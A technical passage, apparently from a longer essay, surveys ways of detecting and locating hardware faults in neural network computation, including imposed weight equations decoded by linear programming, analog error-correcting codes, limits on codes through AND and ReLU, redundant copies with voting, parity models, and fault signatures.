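Ma and colleagues conclude that repeating the calculation may be the most reliable method. They propose that a spare group of processors copy the work of a different group at each training step and compare the gradients. Google used spare machines in a similar way while training Gemini. If the software fixes the order of operations, fault-free processors of the same type should agree exactly, so the comparison needs no threshold and can reveal a difference in the last bit. When two groups disagree, a third run on other hardware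 can show which one is wrong. But each check takes as much computation as the work it repeats, and it finds an intermittent defect only if the spare group is copying the faulty group when the error occurs.

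## Building real-number checks into the weights

The checksums in the previous section are extra numbers that software has to calculate and store. A designer can avoid them by adjusting the weights so that certain sums are exactly zero. Anyone who knows which sums should be zero can then check the weights without a clean copy.

Training does not usually produce such sums, because it adjusts each weight to reduce the network's mistakes without keeping a fixed relation between weights. A weight that changes from 0.01 to 0.16 therefore breaks no rule, so the designer has to impose rules before a check can detect the change.

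### Imposing equations on a trained layer

In *Repair Brain Damage*, Lu, Cho, Jin and Xu impose two sets of equations on a layer. One set covers the stored weights. Each equation has its own list of random coefficients $b_i$, and the layer's weights $w_i$ must satisfy

$$\sum_i b_i\,w_i=0.$$

The other set makes the layer's outputs sum to zero for every input. In a layer with ten outputs, for example, the tenth neuron's weights must equal minus the sum of the other nine neurons' weights. A nonzero sum while the network is running therefore reveals a wrong weight or an arithmetic mistake.

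Lu and colleagues impose the equations after training, by projection. This replaces the trained weights with the set of weights that satisfies every equation and has the smallest total squared change from the originals. The layer takes up no extra space because it keeps the same number of weights, but fewer of them can vary independently. One of their test layers has 5,120 weights, 500 random equations and 512 zero-sum equations (one per input). That leaves 4,108 independent weights, so about 20% of the layer is redundancy.

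The zero-sum equations alone can't locate a wrong weight. If one weight is wrong, the equation for its input fails, and the sum gives the size of the error. But the ten weights on that input all have the coefficient 1, so any of them could be the wrong one. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimal Exponent of the Single-Error Correction Threshold with Fixed Redundancy* that if two values have proportional coefficients in all the checks, no decoder can guarantee to tell which one is wrong, however large the error. Adding a random equation removes the ambiguity, because it gives each of the ten weights a different coefficient.

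### Locating several wrong weights at once

If $B$ holds the coefficients and $e$ the errors in the weights, the residuals are $Be$. With about 1,000 equations and 5,120 possible errors, infinitely many error patterns fit the same residuals.

If only a few weights are wrong, the best guess is the pattern with the fewest errors. No efficient way of finding it is known in general, and trying every combination quickly becomes hopeless, since 5,120 weights already form 13 million pairs. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, look instead for the pattern with the smallest total absolute size:

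$$\text{minimise }\sum_i|e_i|\quad\text{subject to}\quad Be=\text{the residuals}.$$

This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. Under suitable conditions on $B$, its solution is exactly the true error pattern.

Here is a small example. Four weights must satisfy

$$5w_1+4w_2+3w_3=0,\qquad 3w_2+4w_3+5w_4=0.$$

The weights −0.5, 1, −0.5 and −0.2 do. If the third changes from −0.5 to 1.5, the residuals are 6 and 8. Several explanations fit:

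| Errors that would explain 6 and 8 | Total size |
|---|---|
| $w_3$ too high by 2 | 2.0 |
| $w_2$ too high by 1.5, $w_4$ too high by 0.7 | 2.2 |
| $w_1$ too high by 1.2, $w_4$ too high by 1.6 | 2.8 |
| $w_2$ too high by 2.67, $w_1$ too low by 0.93 | 3.6 |

The true error has the smallest total. Each weight's two coefficients can be drawn as an arrow of length 5: (5, 0), (4, 3), (3, 4) and (0, 5). Two lengths of the (3, 4) arrow reach the residuals (6, 8) in a straight line. Any path that uses another arrow is longer, so its total is larger.

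Whether the linear program finds the right errors depends on the check coefficients. With the plain and position-weighted sums from the previous section, an error of 5 at position 2 gives the same residuals as errors of 2.5 at positions 1 and 3. The total error is 5 in both cases, so minimizing it does not identify the right one.

Two errors can still look like one. If $w_1$ is too high by 1.2 and $w_4$ by 1.6, the method wrongly identifies $w_3$ as the faulty value, a miscorrection like those of the Hamming code. More equations make this less likely, but the method is proven to work only when very few values are wrong. For random coefficients and half as many equations as values, Candes and Tao prove that it works when up to 0.023% of the values are wrong. In their experiments it worked up to about 17%. With three quarters as many equations as values, the proven limit is 0.036% and the experimental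 limit is about 34%. Candes and Tao call their proven limits "overly pessimistic", and anyone who uses the method in practice is relying on the experiments.

### The two experiments

Lu and colleagues tested the method on two image classifiers: a network for handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test set, and a larger network for CIFAR-10.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected layer | first, 256 × 784 | output, 10 × 512 |
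| Weights in the layer | 200,704 | 5,120 |
| Trials per setting | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong weights up to which accuracy held | 210 (0.1%) | 210 (4.1%) |

The CIFAR-10 network scored 93.18% before any changes. Its result is believable given Candes and Tao's experiments. It had 210 errors against 1,012 equations, or about one error for every five equations, while Candes and Tao handled about one for every three, though with more redundancy.

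The number of errors in the MNIST experiment is uncertain. Lu and colleagues describe 56 groups of weights with 5 to 30 errors in each, which makes 280 to 1,680 errors, but they give the total as 70 to 420, which would fit 14 groups. Accuracy may therefore have held with up to 210 wrong weights or with up to 840, depending on which count is right.

Both experiments measured accuracy, but their reported results don't include how often the method identified the right weight. A repair that removed the large errors but slightly altered some healthy weights would probably score as well as one that changed only the faulty weights. That may be good enough for an operator who only wants the network to keep working, but an operator looking for a failing memory chip needs to know how many of the weights flagged as faulty were wrong.

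The experiments also provide little evidence about how well the method handles arithmetic mistakes. Lu and colleagues added errors to two of the layer's outputs, but these were typically 0.01 in size, compared with 2 for the errors in the weights. Accuracy would probably have been the same if the method had left them uncorrected. The method finds such mistakes by calculating the layer again, which doesn't help if a permanently defective multiplier repeats its error.

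The redundancy requires extra storage, too. The 500 random equations for the output layer contain 2.56 million coefficients, 500 times as many numbers as the layer itself. Lu and colleagues suggest using the same coefficients for several layers. Software could also regenerate them from a short random seed, leaving much less to store and protect.

### Why the output weights can sum to zero

Each row of the CIFAR-10 output layer holds the weights for one of ten classes, such as "ship" or "frog". Forcing these rows to sum to zero does not limit how the layer can classify images. Lu and colleagues expected the rule to be very restrictive, and they call it "quite surprising" that accuracy did not suffer.

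The layer gives each class a score $z_k=w_k\cdot x$, where $w_k$ is the class's list of weights and $x$ is the input. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The designer subtracts the rows' average, $\bar w$, from each row, which is the smallest change that makes the rows sum to zero. This lowers every score by the same amount, $c=\bar w\cdot x$. The factor $e^{-c}$ then appears in the formula's numerator and in every term of its denominator, so it cancels, and the probabilities stay the same for every possible image.

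Ordinary training already brings some classifiers close to obeying this rule, which is one useful set of equations. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same cancellation. Because the sum of the rows has no effect on the predictions, the training data don't change it. Only weight decay does, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, so the sum fades exponentially towards zero. Measurements on an image classifier called VGG-16 matched this prediction almost perfectly. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.005, both used in the paper, the sum halves about every 1,400 steps.

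The final layer of a language model also feeds a softmax, so applying the same rule there should not change the model's predictions, provided the model doesn't reuse those weights to embed its input. Applying the rule to a hidden layer can change them, because subtracting the same amount from every neuron's sum pushes some sums below zero, where a common activation function sets them to zero.

Unlike the subtraction, imposing the 500 random equations could change the network's predictions. After the subtraction, the output layer has 4,608 free dimensions, and a projection onto 500 random equations removes on average 500/4,608, or 11%, of the weights' squared size. The weights therefore move by about a third of their overall size ($\sqrt{0.11}\approx0.33$). Accuracy probably survives because the change is in a random direction, so its contributions to a class's score from the 512 inputs mostly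 cancel. A network with more classes or closer decisions might lose more accuracy, so a designer would have to measure the loss for each network.

### Rounding and realistic faults

Projection produces weights with many digits, and storing them as int8 or bfloat16 rounds them again. The sums are then no longer exactly zero.

In the four-weight example, rounding each weight by up to 0.01 can shift each residual by up to 0.12. Suppose it shifts them by 0.1 and −0.1. When $w_3$ is too high by 2, the residuals become 6.1 and 7.9, and the linear program returns errors of 1.9 in $w_3$ and 0.1 in $w_2$, so the faulty weight is still easy to identify. When $w_3$ is too high by only 0.05, the residuals become 0.25 and 0.10, and the smallest total comes from errors in $w_1$ and $w_2$, with none in $w_3$.

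For the 5,120 weights of the output layer, int8 rounding would typically shift each random sum by about 21 steps, whereas flipping the lowest bit of a weight shifts it by about one. Combining 500 sums averages out much of this rounding noise, so the method might still locate a single error of several steps. Many small errors at once would be much harder to locate.

Candès and Randall (2006), in *Highly Robust Error Correction by Convex Programming*, adapt the linear program to data that contain small errors, such as rounding, as well as a few gross ones. Their method recovers the data almost as accurately as if there had been no gross errors. This guarantee covers only the repaired values, so a repair can be accurate overall and still identify the wrong positions as faulty.

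Stored weights are rounded only once, so a simpler remedy is to calculate the 500 sums after rounding, store them, and subtract them from every later check. Only new errors then remain. But a designer willing to store 500 sums could have calculated them from the original weights and skipped the projection. The imposed equations save the space those sums would take, about 10% of this layer. The zero-sum rule can survive rounding by itself if the designer rounds nine rows first and sets the tenth to minus their sum, as long as the results fit the int8 range.

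The injected errors also differed from real bit flips. Lu and colleagues drew them from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 and placed them at random. In int8, a bit flip can't cause an error of 2 unless the layer has weights about that large. In bfloat16, most flips of a small weight cause errors closer in size to the noise than any in the experiments. A few flips produce enormous values, but finding those doesn't require a linear program.

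Clusters of flips may do less harm here than in a Hamming code, because with random coefficients it doesn't matter whether the faulty weights are neighbours. But if each group of weights has its own equations, a cluster could put more faults in one group than its equations can handle.

Some changes to a model aren't sparse, most commonly fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on new examples. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on example answers left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, left 68.5% to 96% unchanged.

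Even the sparsest of those updates would change about 205 weights in a layer of 5,120, which is close to the limit in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Fine-tuning on example answers would change more than 4,300. The equations would show that the layer had changed. But a linear program with 1,012 equations has a solution with at most 1,012 errors, so with more than 4,300 changes it could return a list that was far too short and mostly wrong. An operator who fine-tunes a model has to repeat the projection afterwards.

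### What noise allows a code to guarantee

*Analog Error-Correcting Codes* (Roth, 2020) works out how large a fault must be before a set of equations is certain to locate it. The paper deals with chips that store a matrix as an array of resistors and multiply by measuring currents. Every output of such a chip is slightly wrong, and a stuck or short-circuited cell occasionally makes one badly wrong. The same mathematics applies to rounded weights.

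Let $\delta$ be the largest error that counts as noise, and $\Delta$ the size above which the decoder must locate a fault. Roth calls the range between them a "gray area", where the decoder may miss a fault but must not mark a correct value as faulty.

The four-weight example shows why the gap is necessary. With rounding of up to 0.01 per weight, compare these two cases:

| | Change in $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | $w_4$ | Residuals |
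|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_2$ too high by 0.12, plus rounding | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.42 and 0.42 |
| $w_3$ too high by 0.12, plus rounding | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.42 and 0.42 |

No method can tell them apart, because the residuals are identical. Subtracting one case from the other leaves a multiple of (−1, 5, −5, 1), which satisfies both equations and is therefore a codeword. Roth's condition comes from codewords like this one. Divide the largest entry of a codeword by its third largest, ignoring signs, and let $h$ be the highest ratio that any codeword reaches. A decoder can locate one fault if and only if

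$$\frac{\Delta}{\delta}\ge 2(h+1).$$

Here $h=5$, so $\Delta$ must be at least 12 times the noise, or 0.12.

Better coefficients would help, up to a point. Roth proposed spacing the arrows evenly over a half circle, and Li, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Bounds and New Constructions for Single-Error Detection and Correction*, proved that no other pair of equations does better. The smallest possible ratio for $n$ values is $1/\sin^2(\pi/2n)$, which is 6.8 for four values and grows roughly as $0.4n^2$. They also proved that the best ratio for detection alone, with $r$ equations, is $2\lceil n/r\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. With two equations:

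| Values covered | Smallest $\Delta/\delta$ for detecting a fault | For locating it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 104 |
| 32 | 32 | 415 |
| 256 | 256 | about 26,600 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | about 6.8 million |

For long rows, a fault must be about $0.4n$ times as large to be located as to be detected. The estimate for checksums in the previous section also grew in proportion to $n$, although it assumed random rounding errors and these figures allow for the worst possible combination. Choosing better coefficients therefore can't close the gap between detecting and locating when there are only two checks.

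Using more equations slows the growth of the ratio needed to locate a fault. Jiang and colleagues proved that with a fixed number $r$ of equations, this ratio must grow at least as fast as $n^{1+1/(r-1)}$, and Li and colleagues had already found codes that achieve this rate. The ratio grows as $n^2$ with two equations, $n^{1.5}$ with three, and $n^{1.25}$ with five.

Roth also gives a scheme that works much like a Hamming code, in which the number of checks grows with the number of values. Its smallest example protects 12 values with four checks. Each value appears in exactly two checks, and its coefficients in those checks have either the same sign or opposite signs. Four checks form six pairs, and each pair allows two sign patterns, which gives 12 combinations, one per value.

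Each check covers six values, so noise of up to 1 per value can move its residual by at most 6. Suppose the sixth value, which belongs to checks 2 and 3 with opposite signs, is too high by 20. Check 2's residual is then between 14 and 26, check 3's is between −26 and −14, and the other two stay within 6 of zero. Only a fault in the sixth value fits that pattern. Any fault larger than 12 pushes both of its residuals beyond ±6, so the ratio is 12, compared with 59 for the best pair of equations over 12 values.

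66 checks of this kind are enough for 4,096 values, and the ratio falls from 6.8 million to 250. The residuals give the size of the fault only to within the noise of a check, so reloading or recalculating the value is still better than subtracting the estimate.

The guarantee holds only up to the stated number of faults. *A New Class of Geometric Analog Error Correction Codes* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 12 copies of one number, whose true value is 0. The code tolerates noise of 1, can locate five faults and can detect six. If seven copies read 5 and the other five read 3, all of them lie within 1 of 4. The decoder therefore decodes the value as 4 and reports no faults, although every copy is wrong.

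A designer can calculate the ratio for any particular set of equations. When the aim is to locate one fault, the method in *On the Height Profile of Analog Error-Correcting Codes* (Roth, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) solves two linear programs for every pair of values. For the 5,120 weights of the CIFAR-10 layer, it solves about 26 million linear programs, which is laborious but possible. To guarantee the location of 210 faults, it would have to check every set of 420 weights, which no computer could finish.

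## Carrying a check through nonlinear layers

The zero-sum rules in the previous section hold for a layer's sums before the activation function, but not after it. Software therefore can't carry one set of checks through the whole network and read a single syndrome at the output. Designers of logic circuits faced the same problem in the 1950s, and some of their results show which workarounds are possible.

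### What ReLU does to a sum

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two neurons have sums of 1 and −1 before ReLU, and a third neuron carries their total, 0, as a check. After ReLU, the two neurons hold 1 and 0, which add to 1, while the check neuron still holds 0. The check fails even though no hardware fault has occurred.

For a whole layer, let $P$ be the total of the positive sums and $N$ the total of the negative ones, ignoring their signs. After ReLU the neurons add up to $P$. The check neuron holds $P-N$, or zero if that is negative, so a healthy layer misses its check by

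$$P-\max(0,\,P-N)=\min(P,N).$$

For 4,096 sums drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the gap is about 1,600. It varies by about 27 from one input to the next, so subtracting the average gap would leave far too much noise to detect an error in one neuron. Software could calculate the exact gap from the sums, but a wrong sum would then change the expected gap too.

### Why a Hamming code does not survive AND

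Combining two Hamming codewords by XOR (1 where the bits differ) gives another codeword, because XOR is addition modulo 2. AND (1 where both bits are 1) is a different matter. Here it acts on two words of the (7,4) code from the opening section:

| | Data | Stored word |
|---|---|---|
| First input | 1000 | 1110000 |
| Second input | 0001 | 1101001 |
| Bit-by-bit AND | 0000 | 1100000 |
| After the decoder's "repair" | 1000 | 1110000 |

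The circuit calculated every bit correctly, but checks A and B still fail. Their syndrome indicates position 3, so the decoder changes a correct 0 to an 8.

Peter Elias asked in 1958 whether a better code could avoid this. In communication, a good code can make errors as rare as anyone likes while check bits take up a fixed share of the message, and Elias wanted to know whether noisy computation has a similar capacity. According to *On the Capacity of Noisy Computations* (2011), he obtained the first negative results for bit-by-bit logical operations, which Peterson and Rabin (1959) and Winograd (1962) extended.

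Even detecting errors in an AND takes many check bits. Suppose one circuit calculates the AND of two $k$-bit data words, and a separate circuit calculates the check bits of the result from the check bits of the inputs. If two different data words share the same check bits, they differ in some bit $i$. ANDing each of them with the word in which only bit $i$ is 1 gives one result with bit $i$ on and another that is all zeros. The check circuit receives the same inputs both times, so it gives both results the same check bits, and a fault that turns one result into the other goes undetected. Catching every single-bit error therefore requires different check bits for all $2^k$ data words, which takes at least $k$ check bits, as many as a second copy of the data would.

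Winograd's theorem concerns correction. Rachlin and Savage, in *A Framework for Coded Computation*, state it for a code that stores $k$ data bits in $n$ positions, with any two codewords differing in at least $d$ places. If the bit-by-bit AND of two codewords is always the codeword for the AND of their data, then

$$n\ge kd.$$

Let $z$ be the codeword for all-zero data, and call a codeword single-1 if its data has exactly one 1. The AND of any single-1 codeword with $z$ must be $z$, so each single-1 codeword has all the 1s of $z$ plus at least $d$ more. The AND of two different single-1 codewords must also be $z$, so their extra 1s cannot overlap, and $k$ data bits need $k$ separate sets of at least $d$ positions. Correcting one error requires $d=3$, so four data bits need at least 12 positions, the same as three plain copies, while the Hamming code uses seven.

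*Improvements of Winograd's result on computation in the presence of noise* (Ahlswede, 1984) shows that the share of positions that carry data falls to zero as the data get longer, even if the decoder may fail with some fixed probability when bits flip at random.

### A similar limit for ReLU

These theorems are about bits, so they do not cover the real numbers in a network. But a similar argument works for linear checks and ReLU.

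Suppose the codewords are all the rows of numbers that satisfy some set of linear equations, and that applying ReLU to every entry of a codeword always gives another codeword. Leave aside entries that are always zero. Pick an entry $i$, and suppose no other entry is a fixed multiple of it. For any other entry $j$, some codeword then has 1 at $i$ and −1 at $j$. ReLU turns it into a codeword with 1 at $i$, 0 at $j$ and nothing negative. Do this for every $j$, and take the smallest value at each position. The result is still a codeword, because

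$$\min(a,b)=a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b).$$

This vector has 1 in entry $i$ and 0 everywhere else. Adding any multiple of it to a healthy codeword gives another codeword, so an error in entry $i$ alone passes every check. Protecting entry $i$ requires another entry that is always a fixed positive multiple of it, which is effectively a copy.

The argument assumes that the check entries go through ReLU like the other entries, that the equations hold exactly, and that the data can take any values. A design with less overhead than copies has to give up one of these assumptions.

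### Recoding after every step

Rachlin and Savage describe how Daniel Spielman worked around Winograd's theorem in 1996 by allowing the result of each step to be in a weaker code, then converting it back to the original one. The Reed–Solomon codes from the section on stored weights suit this well. The encoder finds a polynomial that passes through the data values and stores the polynomial's values at $n$ points. For bits, AND is multiplication, and multiplying two codewords entry by entry gives the values of the product polynomial. The result is still a Reed–Solomon codeword, but its polynomial has a higher degree, so fewer of the $n$ values are redundant.

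With four data symbols in 16 entries, the degree is at most 3 and the code corrects six errors. After one multiplication, the degree can reach 6 and the code corrects four errors. After a second multiplication, the degree can reach 12 and the code corrects only one. A third would leave no redundancy, so the circuit has to recode before then. Rachlin and Savage call the overhead of Spielman's scheme "quite large" and propose other codes to reduce it.

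ReLU isn't a polynomial, and approximating it closely takes a high-degree one. On inputs between −1 and 1, a polynomial of about degree 14 stays within 0.01 of ReLU. Passing four encoded values through that polynomial would raise the degree from 3 to 42. A code would then need 43 entries to determine the result and 45 to correct one error, while three copies of the four values take 12. The polynomial approach therefore makes sense for arithmetic that is already polynomial, but I can't see it being as efficient as copying for an ordinary network.

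### Layer-by-layer checks and whole copies

The practical methods let each check end at the activation function or compare complete calculations. They differ in cost and in how precisely they locate a fault:

| Method | Extra computation | What it can name |
|---|---|---|
| Checksums on each multiplication, before the activation | roughly 10% to 15% | a wrong entry, if the error is large enough |
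| Two copies, comparing answers | 100% | nothing, only that the copies disagree |
| Three copies and a vote | 200% | the odd copy |
| Two copies, comparing saved values after each block | 100%, plus storage | the block where they first differ |
| The same, with a third machine repeating that block | 100%, plus one block after a disagreement | the block and the copy |

The first method uses the checksums described earlier. Software checks the sums, repairs any error it finds, applies ReLU, and then computes new checksums for the next layer. Repeating ReLU as a precaution adds little computation, because a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons needs about 16.8 million multiplications per token but only 4,096 applications of ReLU.

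Each layer's checks take its inputs as given, so an undetected error in one layer does not make the checks in all later layers fail. This helps locate faults, because the first failed check points to the layer that made the mistake. But if a value changes after one check and before the software calculates the next checksum, the new checksum includes the wrong value and every later check passes. Comparing complete copies detects such changes.

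A vote among three copies is enough for an operator who plans to replace the whole machine, but it doesn't show whether the fault was in a weight, a multiplier or the software.

Saving intermediate values narrows the search. Consider a language model with 32 blocks that passes 4,096 bfloat16 values per token from each block to the next. Saving all of them takes 256 KB per token, or about 130 MB for a prompt of 500 tokens. If the two copies run identical operations in the same order, an 8-byte hash per block is enough to find the first block where they differ, and the hashes for the whole prompt take 256 bytes.

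Suppose the copies agree up to block 11 and differ at block 12. A third machine can run block 12 alone on the agreed output of block 11 to determine which copy went wrong, using about 3% of the computation a third full copy would need. This works even for a momentary fault, as long as both copies saved each block's output. If they kept only hashes, the third machine has to run blocks 1 through 12 from the prompt.

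Both copies must also receive the same tokens. Once one copy generates a different token, the two process different text, and every later comparison fails for that reason alone.

The activation function can hide an error from this comparison too. If a fault changes a neuron's sum from −3 to −1, ReLU gives 0 in both cases. The error does no harm on that input, but the fault remains. Comparing the sums before ReLU would reveal the error, but this requires saving more data.

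### Learned parity models

An approximate check can use fewer resources than a copy. Kosaian and colleagues (2019) designed such a check in *Parity Models* for services that spread requests over many machines, where one slow or failed machine can delay an answer.

Suppose two machines run a network $F$ on images $X_1$ and $X_2$. A third machine receives the sum of the two images, pixel by pixel, and runs a separate network $F_P$, the parity model, trained so that

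$$F_P(X_1+X_2)\approx F(X_1)+F(X_2).$$

If the first answer doesn't arrive, the software estimates it as $F_P(X_1+X_2)-F(X_2)$. This takes one extra machine for every two, half as many as duplicating both.

Here is an invented example with two classes:

| | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first answer | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Correct second answer | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Their sum | 2.3 | 2.4 |
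| Parity model's estimate of the sum | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| First answer recovered from the estimate | 1.8 | 0.7 |

Each recovered score is off by 0.2, but class 1 still wins, and often that is all the user needs.

Locating an error is harder. Even without a fault, the sum of the two answers differs from the estimate by 0.2, so a fault that changes a score by 0.15 is not noticeable. A larger fault would be noticeable, but the mismatch could come from the first answer, the second answer or the parity model. Under the Reed–Solomon rule from earlier, one check can restore a value missing from a known place, but finding a wrong value takes two checks.

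A second parity model, trained to give $F(X_1)+2F(X_2)$, would provide the second check. But if each parity model can be off by 0.2, an error of 0.5 in the first answer could produce residuals of 0.3 and 0.7. Their ratio is 2.3, close to the 2 expected from an error in the second answer, so the fault would be traced to the wrong answer. The parity model may also fit unusual images badly and raise an alarm when the machines are healthy.

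*ApproxIFER* (2021) also notes that each parity model works only with the network it was trained for, and that the method suits cases with one late answer among a few requests, typically fewer than four. ApproxIFER instead sends coded requests to several machines that all run the original network, and uses an approximate code to handle wrong answers as well as late ones.

### Codes for class labels

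Error-correcting output codes apply Hamming's idea to the labels and don't change the network's internal layers. The designer gives each class a codeword and trains one output for each bit. With the (7,4) code, "ship" might be 0110011. If the seven outputs are 0110111, the decoder chooses the nearest codeword and still returns "ship".

The syndrome points to output 5, but this is weak evidence of a hardware fault. Each output is a small classifier trained to separate one group of classes from the rest, and it makes mistakes on difficult images. If each of the seven outputs is wrong on 5% of images, independently of the others, about 30% of images produce at least one wrong output even on hardware with no faults.

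The outputs also usually share the earlier layers, so a fault there can flip several outputs at once. If outputs 3 and 6 flip, the decoder also changes output 5 and produces the codeword of another class, or one that belongs to no class. The code can recover the correct label when a single output is wrong, whatever the cause, but that output may be far from the fault.

### Voting with unreliable parts

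So far the part that compares the copies has been reliable. von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, dropped that assumption. In his model every gate, including the ones that take the vote, gives the wrong output with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. If three copies that should agree are each wrong with probability $\eta$, also independently, the result of the vote is wrong with probability

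$$\eta^*=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2-2\eta^3).$$

With a voting-gate error rate of $\varepsilon=1\%$ and an input error rate of $\eta=5\%$, one vote reduces the error rate to 1.7%. Repeated votes bring it to about 1.03%, but they can't bring it below the gate's own 1%. If $\varepsilon$ is one sixth or more, repeated votes drive the error rate towards 50%.

That calculation covers the most favourable wiring. For an arbitrary circuit, von Neumann's first proof requires $\varepsilon$ below 0.73%, and its construction triples the number of gates for each further step in the circuit. Over 160 steps, this multiplies the number of gates by about $2\times10^{76}$.

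A second construction replaces every wire with a bundle of wires. If at least 93% of them carry a 1, the bundle means 1. If at most 7% do, it means 0, and anything in between is a malfunction. After each operation, the circuit shuffles the wires and combines them in small groups, which pushes the bundle back towards all 1s or all 0s. This works for $\varepsilon$ below 1.07%. Von Neumann calculated that at $\varepsilon=0.5\%$, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 wires in each bundle to run eight hours between errors. He considered this impractical with the technology of the time.

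The tolerable error rate depends on the gates and the wiring. Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, studied formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output feeds only one other gate. They found that formulas built from two-input NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1, can compute reliably below an error rate of about 8.86% per gate but not above it.

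A circuit can therefore keep errors under control even when every part is unreliable. But its restoring steps overwrite the minority values without recording which wires disagreed, so finding a bad gate requires a separate log of the disagreements.

### Networks built around grid codes

Copies work less well against analog noise, where every value is slightly wrong. Averaging $N$ copies reduces independent noise only by a factor of $\sqrt N$, so making it 100 times smaller takes 10,000 copies.

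Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, use a code modelled on grid cells, brain cells that fire in a regular pattern as an animal moves around. The code divides a number $x$ by several whole numbers $\lambda_j$ with no common factors and keeps only the fractional parts, or phases. With 3, 5 and 7, the number 17 becomes 0.667, 0.400 and 0.429. To decode noisy phases $\phi_j$, the network gives each permitted value of $x$ the score

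$$\sum_j\cos\Big[2\pi\Big(\frac{x}{\lambda_j}-\phi_j\Big)\Big]$$

and picks the highest.

Suppose the permitted values are 0, 17, 34, 51, 68 and 85, and noise changes the three phases to 0.70, 0.35 and 0.45. The value 17 scores 2.92 out of 3, and the next-best value, 68, scores 0.89. The decoder therefore returns exactly 17, which removes the noise before it can build up from layer to layer. Adding more phases widens the gap between the scores, so errors become exponentially rarer.

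Zlokapa and colleagues prove that such a network can carry out any Boolean formula of $N$ gates with a chance of error of at most $\epsilon$, using a number of neurons that grows only as $N\log(N/\epsilon)$. The proof makes these assumptions about the noise:

- Each neuron's output receives its own independent noise, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.
- Each connection into a neuron fails with probability $p$.
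- Both $\sigma$ and $p$ lie below fixed thresholds, which do not depend on the size of the formula.

Each neuron has a limited number of connections. The network represents values from a fixed list, and the construction determines its weights and activation functions, so the theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary trained network.

The grid code alone handles the bell-curve noise. To handle failed connections as well, Zlokapa and colleagues place the code inside Evans and Pippenger's NAND construction, which can tolerate the remaining errors as long as each logical NAND fails less than about 9% of the time. With ten phases and 3,000 copies of each, they estimate that the network tolerates $\sigma\approx1.4$ and $p\approx0.7$. They put both values at about 0.5 in real neurons.

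Without copies, the number of phases required grows as $e^{a\sigma^2}$, where $a$ is at least $4\pi^2$ according to the derivation for networks with normally distributed weights. At $\sigma=0.5$, that factor is more than 19,000. Using $R$ copies of each phase reduces the exponent to $a\sigma^2/R$.

Faults in ordinary processors are very different from this noise: they are rare and sometimes very large, and a defective multiplier can repeat the same error every time. The construction also corrects values without identifying which neuron is faulty. A designer could add fault location by comparing the received phases with the corrected ones and looking for a neuron that is persistently far off, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this would work.

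### Copies that fail together

Von Neumann's formula depends on the copies failing independently, and he shuffled the wires in each bundle to preserve that independence. Copies of a deployed network often have more in common than their designer intends, so they may not fail independently.

Suppose each of three copies gives a wrong answer once in a million requests. If the errors are independent, at least two copies are wrong about three times in $10^{12}$ requests. If 1% of each copy's errors have a cause that affects all three in the same way, the vote is wrong about once in $10^8$ requests, more than 3,000 times as often. Adding a fourth or fifth copy subject to the same cause would hardly change that figure.

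The shared cause may be the weights. If a bit flips in the file before three machines load it, all three compute the same wrong answer and the vote is unanimous. The same happens if three runs on one GPU read the same corrupted weights from its memory. Separate machines with separately verified files avoid this, but a bug in shared software or a design error in identical processors can still give every copy the same wrong result.

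Running the copies on different processors and software removes some of these causes, but the copies may then round differently, so the comparison again needs a threshold and can miss small errors. An operator could constantly check identical copies for exact agreement and occasionally run another copy on different hardware and software to look for errors that the identical copies share.

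## Locating a faulty part from the network's behaviour

One way to check a network for faults is to record how it responds to a fixed set of test inputs while it is healthy, then run the same inputs later and compare. This takes less computation than running a second copy of the network, which doubles it. Any change in the responses shows that something is wrong, and the pattern of changes may show where. The comparison checks weights, arithmetic and software at once and needs no check bits. But Hamming chose his groups of bits so that an error in each position would produce a different syndrome. A network's weights aren't chosen that way, so faults in different parts may produce the same pattern of changes.

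### Fault signatures

A fault signature is the pattern of changes that a fault causes in a network's outputs on the test inputs. Take a network with only one neuron, which has two incoming weights and one outgoing weight:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=v\cdot\max(0,\;w_1x_1+w_2x_2),\qquad w_1=1,\;w_2=2,\;v=3.$$

On the test inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), its outputs are 3, 6 and 9. Raising one weight by a small amount $\delta$ changes them as follows:

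| Weight raised by $\delta$ | First output | Second output | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | $3\delta$ | 0 | $3\delta$ |
| $w_2$ | 0 | $3\delta$ | $3\delta$ |
| $v$ | $\delta$ | $2\delta$ | $3\delta$ |

Suppose the outputs are later 4.5, 6 and 10.5. They have changed by 1.5, 0 and 1.5, and the only single fault that explains these changes is an increase of 0.5 in $w_1$.

For a larger network, let $y$ be the list of all outputs on all test inputs. The sensitivity matrix $J$ has one column per weight, and column $J_i$ gives the rate at which each output changes with weight $i$. If weight $i$ changes by a small amount $\delta$, then

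$$\Delta y\approx\delta\,J_i.$$

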